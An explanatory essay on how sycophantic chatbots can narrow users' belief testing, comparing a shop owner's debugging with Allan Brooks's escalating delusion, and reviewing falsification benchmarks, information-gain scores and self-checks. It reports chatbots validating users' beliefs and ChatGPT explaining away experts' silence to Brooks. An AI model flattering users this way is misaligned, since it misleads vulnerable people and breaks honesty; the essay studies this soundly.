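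Sharma and colleagues also found that, in about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion, the distortion arose most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. In most of these conversations, the user built on what Claude had validated, the distortion grew, and the user seldom tested the belief. Some users asked "am I crazy?", as Brooks had, and took each reassurance as proof. These conversations show the belief feedback loop in real use, but the researchers selected them because they looked distorted, so escalation may be much less common elsewhere.

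The shop owner's conversation would probably not appear in these figures, because the researchers first filtered out purely technical uses and her chatbot never told her anything untrue. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for the kinds of risk they studied, which included handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software development. But someone can spend a week on the wrong bug without holding any belief that a rater would call distorted.

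### One continuum or several problems

Some evidence supports placing the shop owner and Brooks at opposite ends of a single scale. In both cases, the answers stay within the user's premise and the next question starts from there. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in moderate cases as in severe ones, and the risk rose fairly steadily with signs that the user was vulnerable. Psychologists also find that mild delusional ideas are common in the general population. Clinical delusions differ from these mainly in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed people are.

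But none of these studies followed people from one end of the scale to the other. Sharma and colleagues rated separate conversations, and the 19 logs came from people who were already at the far end. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not become steadily more certain, although the experiment did not focus on a single belief that the chatbot could build on.

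Even if mild and severe cases share a mechanism, mild cases need not be an early stage of severe ones. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the same rules apply to every user, but those who pass a tipping point tend towards certainty in the falsehood, while the rest drift back towards the truth. If real users behave like this, most mild cases will correct themselves, and studying the average user will reveal little about the few users who don't recover.

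The extreme and ordinary cases also differ in how easily the user can discover a mistake. If the shop owner speeds up her query and the site stays slow, she can see that the query wasn't the main problem, whatever the chatbot says. Brooks couldn't check his mathematics himself, and when experts didn't reply, ChatGPT gave him an explanation for their silence. How far a belief can grow may therefore depend a good deal on whether the person can test it without the chatbot's help.

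The two cases may also differ in outcome. Brooks became convinced while still asking whether he was deluded, whereas the shop owner may be only moderately sure but have no other explanation in mind. Neither the 19 logs nor the Claude conversations show how many explanations people were considering. The evidence therefore supports a shared pattern, in which the system validates a belief and the user builds on it, but it doesn't justify treating ordinary tunnel vision as a mild form of delusion.

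Morrin (2026) calls for studies that measure changes in people's certainty and openness to contrary evidence after they use a chatbot, and that link donated transcripts to the donors' later health. Support groups and newspapers rarely hear from people who start out as Brooks did but stop when they first have doubts, and these studies could also show how many such people there are.

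## How researchers detect that a belief is not being tested

Someone who has stopped testing a belief can look much like someone who has tested it thoroughly and found it sound, because both are confident and neither is still asking questions about it. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how each person became confident. They can record which tests people choose, how useful their questions are, how their confidence changes, or which explanations they are still considering, but each of these measures can be misleading.

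### The tests someone chooses

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Wason's number task for language models. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all odd". On each of 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit the rule. Another model translates each guess into a short program, which checks whether the proposed numbers satisfy the guess. A test is compatible if the numbers satisfy the guess and incompatible otherwise. The score is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones across all games, counting each game only up to the first correct guess.

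A model that made 10 incompatible tests and 40 compatible ones would have a ratio of 0.25, close to the average of 0.24 among Wason's students who announced a wrong rule. Without special instructions, the 11 model versions had ratios between 0.14 and 0.72 and solved between 6% and 73% of their games. Versions with higher ratios tended to solve more games. Among the six versions that reasoned at length before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56% when they were told to try opposites of earlier examples or to look for two complementary rules at once.

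*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories instead of numbers. In one game, the player sees the names of three animals and must discover that the rule is "animals". The examples are all vertebrates, so the player's first guess is usually too narrow. The player states a hypothesis before each test, and a test is positive if the player expects it to fit that hypothesis. The score is the share of tests that are positive. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Across 12 models, a higher share of positive tests went with fewer solved games (a correlation of −0.78). Better models now exist than those tested in either study, so the results are more useful for judging the scores than for judging current AI.

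### When positive tests are the right ones

Klayman and Ha showed that only a positive test can refute a belief that is too broad, so a high share of positive tests does not by itself show a failure to falsify. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games so that beliefs would usually be too narrow. To check this, they had GPT-5-Mini label how each hypothesis related to the true rule. They also used the labels to identify which tests had ruled out a hypothesis. The share of tests that did so, called the conclusive falsification rate, ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

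The rate is a better score than the share of positive tests because a test, whether positive or negative, counts only if it exposes a mistake. Models that ran more positive tests had much lower rates (a correlation of −0.94), but that reflects the design of the games.

Jhaveri and colleagues' results also show that a higher ratio does not always mean more solved games. When Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering, its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19, but the share of games it solved rose from 23% to 34%. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers gave the reasoning model a list of possible rules and told it that all were equally likely. Telling it to think in opposites more than doubled its ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but it solved 79% of games either way.

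Researchers would have to change this method considerably to score people. The models state a hypothesis before every test because their instructions require it, but a chatbot user may never say what she believes. Many of her messages will be requests for help, not tests. She may also stop after three questions, when one more would change the ratio substantially. Outside a game, nobody knows the true rule, so researchers can't calculate a conclusive falsification rate.

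People's strategies also depend on the task. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses. A ratio from one task may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person tests beliefs elsewhere.

### The value of a question

With likelihood ratios, researchers can score a question without having to sort tests into positive and negative. Suppose the shop owner thinks the database and oversized images are equally likely to be slowing her site, and considers two questions:

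| Question | Chance of "yes" if the database is at fault | Chance of "yes" if the images are | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Belief in the database after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any query take over half a second? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Does the page load quickly without its database call? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |

She would learn almost nothing from a "yes" to the slow-query question. It would take about 13 independent "yes" answers to give her as much evidence as seeing one page load quickly without the database. She would learn more from a "no", which is twice as likely if the images are the cause, but she has only a 15% chance of getting one.

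Researchers often combine both answers into an expected information gain, which is how much a question should reduce uncertainty on average. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected gain is about 0.01 bits for the slow-query question and about 0.40 bits for the other.

Such scores agree reasonably well with human judgement. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one annotator compared 200 pairs of questions and preferred the question with the higher expected gain in 153 of them, although the researchers had left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Higher scores also predict faster success. In *GuessingGame* (2025), one language model identified a hidden object by questioning another, and games were 43% shorter when the questions' information gain was one standard deviation higher.

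Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do people ask good questions?*, applied a similar standard to people playing a game and found that they asked useful questions but rarely the best ones. People can also choose a good question and then misread the answer. Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, treated choosing a question and interpreting the answer as separate steps. They found that people may be sensitive to diagnosticity, or how well an answer would distinguish between hypotheses, when they choose what to ask. A score based only on people's questions doesn't measure how well they interpret the answers.

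A related mistake is to collect several facts about one explanation without asking how likely those facts would be under another. Psychologists call this pseudodiagnostic reasoning, and *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) says people sometimes prefer to reason this way. The shop owner would be making this mistake if she checked her database's slow queries, memory use and error log but never asked whether a healthy site's database would look the same.

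The main weakness of likelihood ratios is that someone has to supply the probabilities and the list of rival explanations. For example, if a website is slow, loading a page that doesn't call the database can help show whether the database or the images are at fault. It can't distinguish the images from an advertising script, because the page would load slowly in either case. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* points out that probability estimates are partly subjective, so two people can get different amounts of information from the same result.

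The review also warns against equating information with reduced uncertainty. A screening test that raises the probability of a disease from 0.5% to 50% is highly informative, but leaves the doctor far less certain than before. Similarly, a shop owner who is 99.5% sure of the database might drop to 50% after one good test. A score that rewarded only growing certainty would count that result against her, even though it was the most useful answer she got that afternoon.

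### Confidence and accuracy over rounds

When researchers know the right answer, they can ask people after every round how sure they are and compare this with how often they are right. Suppose ten shop owners each diagnose a problem with their own site. They are 60% sure of their diagnoses, and six are right. After three rounds with a chatbot they are 85% sure, but still only six are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from zero to 25 percentage points.

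Another common measure, the Brier score, takes each person's stated probability of being right, subtracts 1 if they were right or 0 if they were wrong, and averages the squares of the results. Lower scores are better, and in this example the score worsens from 0.24 to 0.30. The owners would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%.

A growing gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show that people stopped testing their beliefs, because they may have run sensible tests and got misleading results. An untested belief can also be right by luck. If the database really is slowing the shop owner's site, her confidence will look well founded whether or not she tested the belief. Comparing confidence with accuracy also requires many people or many questions, because someone who is 85% sure and wrong once may still be perfectly calibrated.

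### Whether conclusions follow the starting point

If people update by Bayes' rule from well-calibrated beliefs, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move just by knowing where they started. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this principle to test language models. They compared a model's belief in a claim before and after it reasoned about the claim, and fitted the equation

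change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The score is the slope M. If M is 0.1 and one claim starts 20 percentage points ahead of another, the gap tends to grow by 2 points. When six models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. M averaged 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for debatable opinions. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

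The score doesn't require a right answer, which makes it useful for real conversations. He and colleagues suggest applying it to people and AI systems together, but the score could miss the feedback loop entirely. In Batista and Griffiths's model, a sycophantic chatbot makes individual users more confident without changing the average belief, so M would be zero. To detect the loop, researchers would have to record which hypothesis each user named and check whether the user's belief in it rose.

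Imprecise ratings would also push M down. Someone who by chance rates a belief too high at first will usually rate it lower the next time, which looks like a move away from the starting point. If true beliefs never changed but had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, M would be −0.2. A bias of that size could hide an effect twice as large as the one He and colleagues found for opinions.

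A positive score can also occur when people test their beliefs but start out underconfident. If people who say they are 60% sure are right 80% of the time, good evidence will make most of them more confident.

Swapping the slant of a question is a more direct test. Researchers can ask a chatbot why a database is slowing a site, then ask in a new conversation why the images are slowing it, and see whether each answer blames the part named in the question. In studies of people, they can assign the slant at random, as Leung and Urminsky did with search terms, and measure how much the two groups' conclusions differ.

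Some difference between the answers is reasonable, because a request for risks should bring up more risks than a request for benefits. The test also shows only that a slanted question can sway someone, not whether that person, left alone, would have later asked the opposite question.

### The range of explanations

These scores don't measure how many explanations a person is considering. If researchers ask the person to list explanations before and after the conversation, they have to group related entries. For example, a slow query, a missing index and a full disk would count as one explanation because all three are problems with the database server.

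Researchers can also sort a user's questions by the cause they concern, without interrupting the conversation. Asking varied questions can help considerably. When the *GuessingGame* researchers stopped a Llama model from repeating question types, its success rate rose from 39% to 80%.

A wide search can also be aimless. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' games, GLM-5 proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling, in 98% of the games it lost, though lost games also last longer, which leaves more chances to make such guesses.

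Researchers can also ask people, "What would change your mind?" A useful answer names something the person could look for that would be more likely if a rival explanation were true. For someone who believes the database is making a web page slow, "if the page were just as slow without the database" is a useful answer. "If someone proved me wrong" is not, because it doesn't name anything to look for. Raters can score answers by this standard, but a person may name a good test and never run it, so researchers also need to see what the person does next. Asking the question may also prompt the person to consider more explanations, which would change the range researchers are trying to measure.

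### Transcripts and the people who label them

Most of these scores depend on someone's interpretation of what a person believed. Participants can think aloud, or write a reason for each test as Wason's students did, and raters label the record. Thinking aloud gives raters more to go on than the questions alone, but people may leave out thoughts they find hard to put into words. Having to state a hypothesis before every test may also make people hold on to it, or question it sooner.

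Researchers can check whether a language model's stated hypothesis is typical by returning the model to the same point and having it guess again, which they can't do with a person. For each of 100 guesses by one model, Jhaveri and colleagues had it guess again ten times from the same point in the game. The new guesses matched the original 82% of the time.

To check the labels, researchers have two raters work separately and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the labels are. If each rater calls 85% of tests positive, they will agree on about 74.5% of tests by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these raters agree on 90% of tests, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

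Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared the models' feedback in the games with a human annotator's judgements. Most models were right 85% to 95% of the time, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.98. The judgements were about whether items and guesses fitted the true rule, which is easier to determine than what a chatbot user believes.

Language models now do much of the labelling. In the Martingale study, GPT-4o rated how strongly each passage supported a claim, and its ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. Results can be worse for messier material, such as the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues had a model label for delusions. Two raters who see only the transcript can also agree perfectly and still both be wrong about what its author was thinking.

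### One conversation scored three ways

Suppose the shop owner believes that the database is at fault and asks five questions. A rater calls each question a compatible test if the database explanation predicts a "yes", and an incompatible test if it predicts a "no". Each likelihood ratio compares how probable the predicted answer is if the database is at fault with how probable it is if the images are at fault.

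| Her question | Type of test | Likelihood ratio | Causes she has raised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any query take over half a second? | Compatible | 1.125 | Database |
| Does the page load quickly without its database call? | Compatible | 4.5 | Database |
| Has my hosting company reported a network fault? | Incompatible | 1 | Database, network |
| How do I speed up the slow query? | Not a test | None | Database, network |
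| What else can slow down a page? | Not a test | None | Database, network |

She ran one incompatible test and two compatible ones. That ratio of 0.5 suggests she was mostly looking for confirmation, but one of the compatible tests, loading the page without its database call, was by far the most informative thing she did.

The label also depends on how she words the question. If she had asked whether the page was still slow without its database call, the test and its likelihood ratio would have been the same, but the rater would have called it incompatible. Her ratio of incompatible to compatible tests would then have risen from 0.5 to 2. Most real questions can be reworded this way, unlike a set of three numbers, which either fits a rule or doesn't.

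The network question improves both her ratio and her range of causes, but its likelihood ratio is 1 because a network fault is equally unlikely whether the database or the images are causing the problem. The question would become very informative if the researchers added the network to the list of rival causes.

Her last question gets no credit as a test, but it is the only one likely to bring up the images. If the chatbot answers with the images and an advertising script, the transcript will contain four causes, only two of which she raised. Her next question would show whether she takes the other two seriously.

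She has tested her belief well once, as measured by the likelihood ratio, but the range of causes she has considered is still narrow. If the page stays slow without the database, the only other cause she has come up with herself is the network. A researcher who used only one of these scores would miss either the good test or the narrow range.

### Whether the user or the system failed

If no contrary evidence appears in a conversation, the user may not have asked for it or the system may have left it out. Xiao and Yu distinguished such possibilities in AI search agents by planting a wrong hypothesis and finding the stage at which the contrary evidence disappeared. Hypotheses that the agents had generated themselves had smaller and less consistent effects than suggestions from a user. The two kinds also differed in content and in how often they were correct, so this doesn't show that agents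 give a hypothesis more weight because it came from a user.

Researchers could check whether a person's question left room for contrary evidence, whether the answer contained any, and whether the person used it. To isolate the last step, they can have the system contradict people regardless of what they ask. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people who used an AI system for self-diagnosis became more confident when it confirmed their own diagnosis but hardly less confident when it contradicted them.

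The size of this asymmetry is surprising because disagreement should change a fairly sure person's confidence more than agreement does. If a person is 80% sure and gives the AI's opinion a likelihood ratio of 4 either way, agreement should raise their confidence to 94% and disagreement should lower it to 50%.

Many participants also switched to the AI's diagnosis when it disagreed with theirs. Deference alone could explain the switching, but the study concludes from the uneven changes in confidence that confirmation bias also played a part. That inference is safest for people who kept their diagnosis. For anyone who switched, the second rating is about a different diagnosis, so it can match the first rating even if the person has lost all confidence in their original diagnosis.

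Researchers also need to know whether people looked for evidence elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) logged every message to a chatbot and used a browser extension to record which other pages participants opened. Such logs give more detail than asking people afterwards whether they checked. Participants reached only 1% of the outside pages through links the chatbot had supplied. But opening a page doesn't necessarily test a belief, since the page may have come from another slanted search.

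Researchers could rerun the conversation to test whether the user's wording or the chatbot kept contrary evidence out of the answer. They would send a neutral version of the question to the same chatbot, and the original question to a chatbot instructed to include the best evidence against the user's belief. If the neutral question produces contrary evidence that the original did not, the wording affected the answer. If only the instructed chatbot mentions that evidence, the ordinary one could have included it without being asked but didn't.

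This would show which change helps but not who is to blame. The shop owner asked how to find slow queries and got a correct answer. Whether the chatbot should also have asked why she suspected the database depends on what people expect of chatbots.

### Checks that users can make themselves

Users can watch for some of the same signs. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe gradual, often unnoticed changes over repeated conversations as drift. Cognitive drift affects what people believe, how sure they are and which interpretations they still entertain. Behavioural drift affects what they do, for example when they check less or hand more tasks to the AI. Drift can be useful, as when someone learns a skill, so their concern is with changes that nobody notices or manages. They propose simple routines for four moments:

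| Moment | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Turning to the chatbot by habit when mistakes would be costly | Decide whether it is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plan to consult an independent source |
| During a conversation | Sudden confidence, or an unusually smooth answer | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style |
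| Over days or weeks | Rephrasing the same question, or growing certainty within one framing | Pause, or ask for alternatives and reasons the framing might mislead |
| Before acting | A feeling that there is no need to check | Make an independent check that suits the stakes, and delay major decisions |

The paper reports no tests of these routines. It calls for experiments on whether they improve people's calibration, make them verify more often, and keep their judgements stable when the same content appears in another format.

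Some evidence supports related techniques. In Leung and Urminsky's work, people who considered the opposite search term beforehand ended up with less divided beliefs. In another study, training people to think in opposites helped them with Wason's task, and Jhaveri and colleagues took from it the instruction that helped their reasoning models. Neither result shows that someone would remember to use a routine in the middle of a long conversation.

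Asking a chatbot for a counterargument is mainly useful for widening the range of explanations a user considers. Judging by the likelihood ratio, an independent check can be more useful, provided that its result would differ if the belief were false.

Repeated rephrasing is a useful signal to stop because users can see it in their own messages without having to judge their own confidence. Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, would have had many warnings. The signal can also be a false alarm, since people rephrase questions when a chatbot has misunderstood them.

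It also works only if the user is paying attention, which drift makes less likely. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest putting some checks into a chatbot's standing instructions, such as a request to play devil's advocate. Users would not have to remember the checks, but the checks would depend on the same system that had helped narrow their questions.
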